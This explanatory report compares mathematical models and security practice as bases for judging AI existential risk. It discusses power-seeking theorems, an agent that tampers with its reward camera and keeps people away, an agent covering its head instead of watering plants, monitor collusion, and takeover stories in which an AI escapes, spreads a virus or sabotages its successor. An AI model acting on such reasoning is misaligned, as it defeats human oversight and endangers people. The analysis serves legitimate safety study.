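# Mathematics or security practice: which expertise is the better basis for judging existential risk from AI

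## The question and the people who dispute it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or permanently remove humanity's ability to shape its own future. Estimates of its likelihood range from practically zero to over 50%. Some people base their estimates on mathematics, using theorems about how a perfectly rational agent behaves, formal models and explicit probability calculations. Others draw on their experience defending computer networks, serving in the armed forces or guarding sites. People now debate publicly which background is the better guide. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger,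 who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

Someone reasoning from mathematics might start with an agent that always picks the action that best serves its goal, and ask what it would do about the people who can switch it off. An agent that has been switched off can pursue hardly any goal, so for a wide range of goals the best plan includes staying in operation and keeping resources. Theorists call this instrumental convergence, and infer from it that a capable enough machine will resist correction unless its designers find a way to prevent that. They can infer this without knowing which machine it will be, or where and when it will run.

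Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international relations and former US Navy intelligence officer, starts instead from what an attacker would need in practice. When a news story suggested in October 2025 that biological warfare with AI was close, Lindsay (2025) objected on social media that the story covered only one part of research and development. He argued that a long and complicated path still led from there to a weapon, then to the capacity to use it in an operation, and then to somebody with a strategic reason to do so. His argument and the theorist's have little overlap. The theorist has not shown that resistance would work, and Lindsay's objection leaves open what goals a machine might develop.

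In this report, *loss of control* means a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. It may not lead to extinction, so a probability for one is not a probability for the other. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years, while the 10% or 20% odds that Axios describes are for "AI catastrophe", which could cover much more. A *modeller* judges AI risk mainly from theorems, formal models or explicit probability calculations. A *practitioner* judges it mainly from working experience in information security, military affairs or physical security. These labels depend on the evidence a person relies on, not their job title, and many people use both kinds.

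Security practitioners usually begin with a *threat model*, a description of who might attack, by what means and with what aims, and judge a defence against it. In a forum comment, a security tester who posts as elspood and has worked in the trade since 2000 pointed out that Israeli airport security assumes a rather extreme threat and handles less traffic, and so relies on behavioural cues, unpredictable questions and profiling. A reinforced cockpit door is meant to stop a different attacker, a hijacker with a gun or a knife. In a threat model for AI, the attacker may be a system that nobody has built yet.

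### Three questions inside one

Judging the risk of an AI takeover means answering three questions: would an AI system try, could it succeed, and would people stop it? In probabilities,

P(takeover) = P(it tries) × P(it has the means, given that it tries) × P(people fail to stop it, given both).

With invented values of 50%, 20% and 50%, the product is 5%. If the middle value should have been 2%, the correct product is 0.5%. An expert who is excellent on one value and careless about another can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten.

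The theory of agents, philosophy and, increasingly, experiments on running models are most useful for judging whether an AI would try to cause a catastrophe. A security tester can take the attacker's motive for granted because criminals and hostile states exist, but an AI's motive is disputed. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak (2026) bases his answer on observations of current models, which neither a theorem nor a career in network defence could supply. He writes that these models cheat, cut corners and disobey, but that their failures stay related to the task and they mostly do not pretend to do one thing while pursuing an unrelated goal of their own. He calls this "bounded misalignment" and concedes that scheming could still emerge in more capable systems.

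Security practitioners have relevant experience for judging whether an attack by an AI could succeed. Cyberattacks happen all the time, while attacks with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons are very rare. Barak, though a theorist, gives the reason a practitioner would give, which is that the attacker has to obtain materials, manufacture a weapon and distribute it, all without detection. But practitioners know these obstacles from contests between humans. Standard game theory assumes that both players know every available move. Barak observes that a player with a large enough advantage in intelligence could predict its opponent's strategy and have moves the opponent has never thought of. Neither experience nor theory has settled how far the known obstacles would still hold against such a player.

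Whether people would stop it depends on institutions: who notices, who has the authority to act, and what they would lose by acting. Political scientists, lawyers and regulators know about this, and so do people who have spent years reporting faults to organisations that did not want to hear about them. *Security Mindset* (elspood, 2022), a post named after Bruce Schneier's term for the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail, reports that leadership support for security, meaning incentives, predicted an organisation's rate of software defects better than anything else. The post also cites the retailer TJX, whose share price recovered quickly after one of the largest data breaches in history. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak writes that the worst news in the field is that society is not ready for AI and shows no sign of getting ready.

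The three questions are harder to separate in practice than on paper. A system that expects people to stop it has a reason to wait until they can't, so whether it would try depends partly on the answers to the other two. That makes it risky to get one probability from each kind of expert and multiply them. The split also fits deliberate takeover better than other routes to disaster. In a catastrophe caused by misuse, it is a person who tries to do harm. And if the arrival of highly capable AI does go badly, Barak guesses that the cause will be a "hot mess", his term for an accumulation of many harms with no single culprit, which could happen without any person or AI intending a disaster.

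### How the field came to lean on theory

Concern about machines slipping out of human control began among mathematicians and philosophers. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes back to a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, which warned that as machines became more capable, the catastrophe of their dominance came closer. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the modern field of AI safety grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of a machine that maximises paperclips, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a research centre at Berkeley.

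MIRI's early research programme, agent foundations, was mathematics in the ordinary sense. Its researchers asked how an ideal reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved, how it should choose when other agents can predict its choice, and what would make it accept correction from its operators. Suppose, for example, that an agent acts only on what it can prove safe, and wants to build a successor that reasons by the same rules. The obvious way to certify the successor is to prove that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem blocks this, because a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove, for every statement, that if the system proves the statement then the statement holds. MIRI's mathematicians spent years looking for ways around this obstacle. At some stages little of this work reached outside critics because,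 as *Defining alignment research* notes, MIRI thought it might also make AI more capable and kept it secret.

The simplest explanation for this emphasis on theory is that there was little else to study. Penetration testers need a system to attack, and in the 2000s no general-purpose AI existed, but researchers could still work on conjectures about ideal agents. Most academics stayed away. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently they dismissed the subject as "very fringe".

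So the field trained its own people. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Ahmed and colleagues describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They find it at work in web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It is held together by ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of effort, and from longtermism, the view that the far future matters a great deal morally. They give the example of a computer science undergraduate who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the forums in the evenings. The student can follow this route without meeting anyone who has broken into a network or guarded a weapons store. By describing how the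 community sustains its beliefs, the study helps to explain why forecasts and abstract argument carried such weight there, but it does not show that they mislead.

Admission rules probably had the same effect. Authors join the Alignment Forum, the field's more selective discussion site, by winning the trust of existing members, for example by posting a lot of good work on its sister site LessWrong. Transformer reports that, according to the moderators, working on alignment for a living is not sufficient. These rules favor people who argue well in writing, which a good incident responder may not do.

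By 2026 the membership looks different. A growing share of the research takes place inside AI companies and at non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and computer science departments that once avoided the field now have many interested students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. *What just happened?* calls the approach that tied researchers to the three leading companies "pragmatic alignment", and argues that it left too little difference between making AI safe and making it more powerful. People from other disciplines have also joined. For his autumn 2026 course on AI safety at Harvard, Barak (2026) assigned the second lecture, on cyber capabilities, to the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, and the fifth to the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones. One syllabus is weak evidence, but this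 one would have been unusual in MIRI's early years.

Complaints about recruitment persist on the field's own forums. One is that the field hires for mathematical literacy and skill at condensing vague worries into named concepts, but hardly at all for empirical social science, although it keeps trying to predict how whole societies will respond to its proposals. *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (2025) praises the early organisers but lists among their mistakes a supply of talent too narrowly suited to the needs of research. The complaint closest to the dispute between modellers and practitioners comes from a reader of elspood's post, in the thread on its section *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*. This reader argues that the field has too few people looking for flaws, because solving alignment would bring fame while finding a flaw in a colleague's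 proposal mostly annoys the colleague. Professional security testing solved that problem by paying people to find flaws, and elspood suggested in reply that alignment should offer bounties too.

### Alarm and calm in both groups

You cannot tell a person's verdict on AI risk from how they reason about it. Yudkowsky, whose institute built its programme on the theory of ideal agents, holds that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions is the death of everyone on Earth. Even his approach is not purely mathematical, since he published two essays on the *security mindset* in 2017. Barak, a computer science professor at Harvard who also works on OpenAI's alignment team, models misalignment as a quantity governed by a differential equation. He thinks its rate of change is unlikely to be exactly zero, so he expects misalignment either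 to grow or to shrink as AI systems help build their successors, and he is optimistic that people can make it shrink. He does not rule out a takeover, but in a forum comment he agreed that no model existing at the time could cause human extinction.

The practitioners disagree just as sharply. elspood expects an unaligned superintelligence to cause "total annihilation" by default, but admits that this is an intuition, formed by twenty years of watching people fail to secure simple web applications, and offers no chain of events that would lead there. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a single system better than people at every kind of thinking, and puts the chance that it appears by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He worries far more about ordinary politics and about wars that leaders start because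 they expect too much of AI.

| | Alarmed | Less alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Modeller** | Eliezer Yudkowsky: everyone's death is the likeliest result of building superhuman AI | Boaz Barak: takeover is possible but looks less likely than it did, and should give warning signs |
| **Practitioner** | elspood: an unaligned superintelligence means annihilation by default | Jon Lindsay: AGI itself is a near-zero prospect, and ordinary politics is the greater danger |

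Two of these placements need a caveat. Barak's relative calm rests at least as much on how current models behave as on any equation. Lindsay, who served on active duty from 1996 to 2003, draws on philosophy as well as his Navy experience. On whether a machine would try, he quotes John Haugeland's line that computers "don't give a damn", an answer he could not have learned from intelligence work.

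Military experience alone does not lead to Lindsay's conclusion either. Zweibelson, a combat veteran of Iraq and Afghanistan who directs the US Space Command's Strategic Innovation Group, argues in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* that conventional military frameworks cannot contain or manage AGI. He wants the "Free World" to build AGI first and to avert the existential risks that would remain even if it did. Some security scholars are alarmed too. Dawn Song, the most cited researcher in computer security and privacy, and the cryptographer Martin Hellman both signed the one-sentence warning about extinction announced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The warning does not include their reasons for signing.

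Hardly anyone argues directly about which expertise should count. Another reader of elspood's post called computer security one of the best places to learn about the problems AI control and alignment will face, and had seen very little writing that connected the two. elspood was more guarded, writing in the same discussion that alignment is in many ways "an oblique or orthogonal problem" to software security. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) comes closest to openly disputing who should have authority to judge the risk. It argues that AI companies and safety organisations have replaced the risk thresholds that societies settled on for nuclear and defence systems with tolerances skewed by talk of an arms race and speculation about extinction. Otherwise the disagreement shows up indirectly, in what evidence people ask for before taking a danger seriously, such as a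 derivation or a working exploit.

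## The case for mathematical models

No AI system has ever permanently taken control from humanity, and this could happen only once, so nobody can estimate its chance from past cases as a motor insurer does with accidents. A long run of years without a catastrophe is also weak evidence of safety, because the systems that worry people did not exist in most of those years. The alternative is to reason from structure by asking what kind of agent developers are building, what choices it would face, and which of those choices would serve its goals.

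Modelling also requires people to write down their assumptions. When someone with long experience says that a danger feels remote, critics have little specific to dispute. A theorem has explicit conditions, so anyone who disagrees with the conclusion can look for a condition that fails. Critics have examined the field's best-known theorem in this way, and some of the harshest criticism came from its lead author.

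### A theorem about seeking power

By 2019 well-known AI researchers were debating whether an intelligent machine would try to gain power, or whether people who expected this were projecting human drives onto it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the debate with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked which actions would be best for most of the goals an agent might have.

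In a small example that captures most of the idea, an agent stands at a junction with two exits. The left exit leads to a single end state, Off, where the agent stays forever. The right exit leads to a corridor with three doors, each of which opens onto another end state. Each of the four end states has a reward drawn independently at random between 0 and 1. If the agent cares almost entirely about the long run, it should take the exit that leads to the highest reward. Each end state is equally likely to have that reward, so the right exit is best three times in four, even though nothing in the rewards was designed to favour staying on. With 99 doors in the corridor, Off would be best only one time in a hundred.

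The result depends on how patient the agent is. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares the reward of Off with the reward of standing in the corridor, and each is higher half the time. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's plain-language companion to the paper, makes the same point with a choice between eating candy now and waiting, which leaves both a chocolate bar and a hug available. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an agent moving between states and collecting rewards.) As the agent gives more weight to the future, waiting becomes the best action for more goals.

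Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent could do from there on. In symbols,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is the state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent weighs later rewards. V\* is the most value the agent could collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. E averages over the possible goals, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. For Off the formula gives 1/2, the average of one random number. For the corridor it gives 3/4, the average of the highest of three. Going right is therefore power-seeking in the paper's sense, as well as the best action for most goals.

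Assuming independent random rewards is convenient, but later versions of the proof do without it. Any four different rewards, chosen for whatever reason, can be arranged over the four end states in 24 ways. The highest reward lands on Off in 6 of them and behind the right exit in the other 18. In the general proof, whenever an arrangement makes the smaller group of end states the better destination, swapping that group's rewards with those of matching states in the larger group makes the larger group better. The larger group is therefore better in at least as many arrangements as the smaller one. "Most" in the theorem means most rearrangements of the rewards, with each counted equally.

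Shutdown fits the pattern because designers of such models usually represent it as a single state that the agent cannot leave, while an agent that keeps running can reach many others. The paper illustrates this with a version of Pac-Man that keeps the rules but replaces the score with arbitrary rewards. Touching a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, whereas a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other outcomes. For most reward functions, the best policy therefore avoids the ghosts, even though hardly any of those functions resemble the real score.

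This result is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action gives the agent more power than another (3/4 against 2/3 on the formula above) but is the best action for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest. We therefore learn something from the theorem about the structure of environments in which people can switch an agent off. The theorem also answers the charge of projecting human instincts onto AI, since the tendency to seek power is derived by counting the agent's options.

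### What the theorem leaves out

Turner and colleagues proved their result for an agent that sees everything relevant in a world with a finite number of states and always acts optimally for its reward. They point out that most real tasks hide information and that trained systems rarely act optimally. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the rearrangements of a reward function are not all equally likely in practice. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they say they have not shown that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

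Turner (2022) drew a much stronger conclusion in his doctoral thesis, writing in the abstract that because most agent goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". Less than a year later, in May 2023, he added a warning to the top of his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He still thought the post was beautiful and technically correct, but he called it "practically irrelevant to alignment" and its picture of reward "cripplingly unrealistic".

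His objection is that the theorem treats reward as the thing the agent is trying to get. In practice, developers use reward during training to adjust a system's internal parameters, so that behaviour which scored well becomes more likely. The resulting system has whatever dispositions those adjustments produced, and it need not pursue reward at all. In the toy case, a system that acquired a firm habit of going left during training will go left even when the table of rewards makes another choice optimal. Turner's follow-up work relaxed the requirement of optimal action and extended the result to many other ways of making decisions. That removes one weak assumption but leaves open which goals training will produce.

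In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorem does not by itself show that AI would cause a catastrophe. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To get from "power is useful" to "AI will disempower humanity", someone has to show that many agents would want power strongly enough to disempower humanity for it. The theorem shows that shutdown is a poor move for most goals. In the argument about existential risk, this is mainly a reply to people who say that we could always switch off a system that was already trying to take over, and it does not show that a system would try.

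Thorstad also used the same counting to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose we replace Off with Dreamland, a large closed wing of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep. If Dreamland has ten rooms and the corridor still has three, the best of the thirteen end states is in Dreamland ten times in thirteen, so the theorem implies that most agents should enter and never leave. If they would, the danger has an easy fix. But if a clever agent would see that ten rooms of counting sheep are no better than one, then counting states doesn't reliably predict what an agent will do. I find this the most damaging objection to any practical use of the theorem, because the answer changes with how the modeller divides the world into states.

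Thorstad's remaining objection is to the shuffling of rewards. A designer might want the agent to switch itself off rather than do harm, and succeed in giving Off the highest reward. Eighteen of the 24 rearrangements would send the agent right, but they describe agents that nobody built. Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. Most ways of shuffling his values over those outcomes favour a crime, but it is hardly luck that he helps her. A modeller can reply that developers do not write an AI's values into a table. They train the AI, and training may not produce the arrangement they wanted. Experiments on trained systems are needed to measure how often they miss it and by how much.

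The theory may still have more to offer for very capable systems. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. The claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This is another reason why experts on what an agent would want need some help from experts on what it could do.

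### Agents that take over their own reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne used a different argument to reach an alarming conclusion in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI as its reward. The AI's experience fits equally well with the reward being the number on the box or whatever number the camera sees. The AI can easily test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, the AI has learned that it can get more reward by controlling the camera than by improving the world.

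From then on, its best plan is to keep the camera reading 1 for as long as possible. People might remove the paper, so it has a reason to keep them away, and more energy and better defences always reduce the chance of interference a little further. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably intervene in its own reward, with catastrophic consequences.

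Mathematical models make their assumptions explicit. One model assumes that an AI agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as a person does and plans rationally under uncertainty, running experiments when they are worthwhile. The agent has no strong built-in preference for the explanation its designers had in mind over a rival one, and it loses little by testing the two. It has enough possible actions for intervention to be feasible. Finally, it can beat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all. The argument relies heavily on this last assumption, which covers most of what a soldier or a network defender would want to dispute.

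Simple systems already do something similar on a small scale. Thorstad mentions an agent whose designers rewarded it for having few visibly dry tomato plants. It learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. But he doubts that language models would follow a badly stated goal so literally. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already well behind the best at the time, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understands what people want, but weaker evidence of how a system would act if it had the means, because a system can describe good conduct without following it. Turner's objection also applies here, since the argument needs an agent that plans to maximise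 its future reward, and training by reward may not produce one.

### Multiplying the steps

Theorems do not give a probability of catastrophe. To get one, Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divided the path to disaster into six steps in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability that each step would happen by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones had, and multiplied the six probabilities.

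| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
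| The problem grows until all of humanity is disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The arithmetic is simple, and the six inputs are Carlsmith's judgement. Because he lists them separately, a reader who disagrees with the result can identify which step they dispute. A sceptic about AI progress can lower the first estimate, 65%, and keep the other five. Thorstad criticises the third and fourth steps because he thinks the leading arguments for both depend on instrumental convergence. A security practitioner would probably start with the fifth.

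Small changes to the factors change the answer a lot, though. Raising every factor by ten percentage points, with the last one capped at 100%, gives about 13%, while lowering every factor by ten points gives 1.6%. Few people could be confident that their estimate for any of these steps was accurate to within ten points, so the calculation is compatible with answers that differ by a factor of eight. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, about a year after he published the report.

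Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps makes the final estimate too low, an error Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to assign 97% to anything uncertain, so each additional step tends to shrink the product, and an author can make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. People also find it hard to condition each step on the earlier ones. Suppose that misaligned AI systems have already done enormous damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it. We would then know that those efforts were failing, so the chance of total failure should go up. Someone who estimates that chance using only what we know today will set it too low.

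Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast for Donald Trump illustrates the problem. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump's win does not by itself refute that forecast, but the stages were plainly not independent, since a candidate who survives three of them has shown strengths that will help with the others. Carlsmith's chain also counts only one route to catastrophe, so its total omits catastrophes that skip a step, for instance because a person rather than a misaligned agent is trying to cause harm. None of this shows that Carlsmith's number is too low, because he may have allowed for the dependence when he chose his factors, and excessive pessimism at every step would make the result too high.

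In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, called on AI companies to do calculations of this kind themselves, working out the probability that people would lose control of any superintelligence they build. This probability is called the "Compton constant" after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project who considered the chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark argued that a company should have to produce a percentage rather than just feel good about its system.

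He and three MIT colleagues had just published an attempt to estimate one input to such a calculation. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) treats supervision as a contest between a weaker AI and a stronger one, and rates both as chess players are rated. When the stronger side was 400 points ahead, the overseer won about half of the contests in a debating game and fewer than 15% in three other games. Such measurements are useful, but a company's real system is very different from a game with agreed rules, and there is no accepted method for using results from one to estimate the risk from the other. Two honest companies could report 1% and 60%. Publishing the figures would at least show which assumptions they disagreed about, though the figures would measure the risk of losing control, not of extinction.

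### The chance that the model is wrong

A calculation can be free of arithmetical mistakes and still rest on a false assumption. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg deal with this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about risks with low probabilities and very high stakes. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

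A risk report normally gives only P(X|A), the probability of an event X if the report's own reasoning A is right. The public needs P(X), the probability of the event whether or not that reasoning is right. The two differ because of *model uncertainty*, which can matter more than everything in the report when the estimate is extreme.

In an example with invented numbers, a safety panel clears a physics experiment after calculating that the chance of disaster is one in a billion. Suppose that one in a thousand arguments of this quality contains a serious error, and that if this one does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. Multiplying these two probabilities gives a one-in-a-million chance that the argument is flawed and disaster follows. The experiment is therefore about a thousand times more dangerous than the panel reported, even though no one has found a mistake in its argument.

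The same formula weakens confident predictions of doom. Suppose a theorist's argument implies that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone with 99% probability. A reader finds the argument persuasive but gives it only a 60% chance of being sound, and thinks the risk is 5% if it is unsound. The reader's estimate should be 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 61%. That risk is still horrifying, but the estimate accounts for the possibility that training produces agents unlike those the argument describes.

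Modellers can include their own fallibility in the calculation, which favours them in one respect but also limits what they can claim. An argument can't establish the chance that it is itself unsound, so modellers have to estimate that from the record of similar arguments, or from people who know how such arguments tend to fail, who are often practitioners. The probability of disaster if the argument is unsound, P(X|not A), is even harder to estimate, because by definition the model can't help. An analyst who arbitrarily sets it at one in a thousand can make any far-fetched disaster look worth worrying about.

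### Could a proof certify an AI as safe?

Some modellers hope to use mathematics to make AI safe as well as to estimate the danger. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David "davidad" Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Tegmark, describes how a developer might prove that a system will stay within safe limits. The developer needs a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The proof could cover a simpler gatekeeper, which blocks any action without a certificate, instead of the inside of a huge neural network.

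Andrew Dickson set out the main objections the same year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that a proof is about symbols, and supports a claim about the physical world only as far as the model matches that world. Nobody has a model that matches well enough for the threats people fear most. To prove that a new DNA sequence could never harm anyone, you would need to predict its effects throughout the human body. You would also need accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Someone would then have to keep inspecting the machines, because certifying a design does not stop anyone from tampering with the hardware. Cryptographers have had a similar difficulty with their own security proofs.

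Critics, elspood among them, sometimes make the stronger claim that such proofs are impossible in principle. Their usual reason is the *halting problem*. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a method existed, you could write a program that applied the method to itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, applies the argument to AI. If you add to any program an instruction to do something harmful as soon as it finishes, a method that could always recognise harmful programs would also reveal whether the original program finishes. Turing proved that no method can do that for every program.

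This reasoning is valid, but it rules out only a method that works for every possible program. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs. It is easy to prove, for example, that a ten-line program that only prints a number will halt. The best-known large example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other software on a computer may do. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave exactly as their specification requires. The proof was possible because they wrote the kernel with it in mind. A safety engineer can likewise require a proof and reject any program that lacks one, including many that would have been harmless.

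The seL4 project also shows how much work this takes. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years, and it assumed, among other things, that the hardware works correctly. A frontier AI model is vastly larger than seL4, nobody designed its parameters to make proofs easy, and there is no accepted specification of "does not harm humanity" to prove. These are the obstacles Dickson describes, and the halting problem adds little to them.

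The publicly funded British research agency ARIA set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to pursue the idea, with Dalrymple as its director and a budget of £59 million. Yet in 2026 verification of ordinary software was still a distant aim. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak calls it a "holy grail" for complex and widely used programs, and says AI could help people approach it in the longer term. Verifying such programs would close many of the security holes that human or AI attackers could exploit, but it would not establish what an AI system was trying to do.

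### A mathematically trained author's different picture

Barak's essay shows that someone with mathematical training need not expect a single rogue agent. He discusses two stories of AI takeover. In Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable comes to want to escape, copies itself out of the company that made it, and releases a virus so that desperate people will give it computing power to find a cure. In *AI 2027*, each generation of AI helps to build the next, until a misaligned one deliberately makes its successor worse. Barak finds the second story much more realistic because it needs no sudden jump in ability and takes place inside plausible institutions, though he thinks it has become less likely.

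Barak's main reason is that he expects AI systems to be able to watch each other. If misalignment is bounded in his sense, a model instructed to do a task and another instructed to monitor it will not secretly cooperate on some third aim. Adding monitors then helps. If each one independently misses half of all violations, five together miss one in 32. If the monitors all collude with the system they are watching, they miss every violation, however many monitors there are. Bounded misalignment would also let developers use a stronger model to watch a weaker one, since greater ability would not make a model less trustworthy. The argument depends on the assumption that the monitors do not collude, and Barak admits that tests for scheming will become harder as models get better at recognising their situation.

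Barak offers one observation against the idea that models behave well only because they cannot plan. An OpenAI model had recently disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and a summary of its reasoning was 125 pages long. A system that can carry out a plan of that length should be capable of some scheming, but Barak has not seen any. This evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because long mathematical work is a different skill from deceiving an overseer.

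Barak considers a "hot mess" the most likely scenario and compares it to the outbreak of the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his sketch, voters blame AI for heavy job losses, and opposition slows the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies keep it for their most profitable customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and restricts new models to the laboratories and national security. China starts a secret programme, each side fears the other, and eventually one believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

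A model of one agent choosing between two exits leaves out voters, customers and rival governments. Barak could not have foreseen this outcome from that model or from his own differential equation for misalignment. His sketch also affects what people should do, because measures against one danger can make another worse. Restricting the best models to a few trusted institutions may hinder terrorists and rogue AI, but it also concentrates power and adds to the secrecy that drives the race in his scenario.

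Barak does not claim to have proved any of this, and he does not precisely define bounded misalignment. He claims that developers who monitor their systems carefully enough, during training and after release, will be able to tell if misalignment stops being bounded.

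## The case from information security

Barak expects developers to monitor their AI systems closely enough to notice if misalignment stops being bounded. A security tester would start by looking for ways it could grow unnoticed. Testers develop this habit because attackers, unlike the wind on a bridge, study their target for weak points and try another attack when one fails. Information security has spent longer than any other field building software to withstand intelligent opponents and seeing designs fail that their makers were sure about.

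Security practitioners also find out when they are wrong. A tester who claims that a website is insecure can usually find out soon by trying to break in. Theorists have no comparable way to check the claim that most ideal agents would avoid shutdown. So if advanced AI systems are going to behave like intelligent opponents, we should want the opinion of people who have spent their careers losing to such opponents and studying why they lost.

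Schneier's security mindset is easiest to see in how people teach it. In an example that Yudkowsky cites, a professor gave an exam that asked for the first 100 digits of pi, which almost nobody knows, so the students had to find a way to cheat. *Security Mindset*, by the security tester elspood, describes asking software teams to write three "abuser stories" for every new feature, each about a way somebody could misuse it. For a shop that accepts payments, one story might be about a customer who tries to pay minus $100.

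### Blocking attacks and removing assumptions

In November 2017 Yudkowsky published two fictional dialogues about this way of thinking and what it means for AI. In the first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a security professional called Coral explains to Amber, a philanthropist, why making a program secure is harder than making it work. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of those make it misbehave. Even at a billion random inputs per second, a bad one will almost certainly not turn up before the end of the universe. But somebody who understands the program can search for a bad input and may well find one. Years of trouble-free ordinary use are therefore poor evidence that a system is secure.

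Coral then divides the security mindset into an easier and a harder skill. The easier one, *ordinary paranoia*, is imagining attacks and blocking them. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that someone will steal the file of users' passwords, and so hides or encrypts it. But the computer must decrypt the file to check a password, so the key has to be on the machine, where a thief can look for it too.

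The harder skill is to find an assumption that the defence relies on and remove it. The first programmer assumed that nobody would ever read the password file. Coral removes the need for that assumption by not storing passwords. The computer keeps only a *hash* of each one, the result of a calculation that is easy to do and impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes whatever the user typed and compares the two results. A thief who reads the entire file still has no password to type in.

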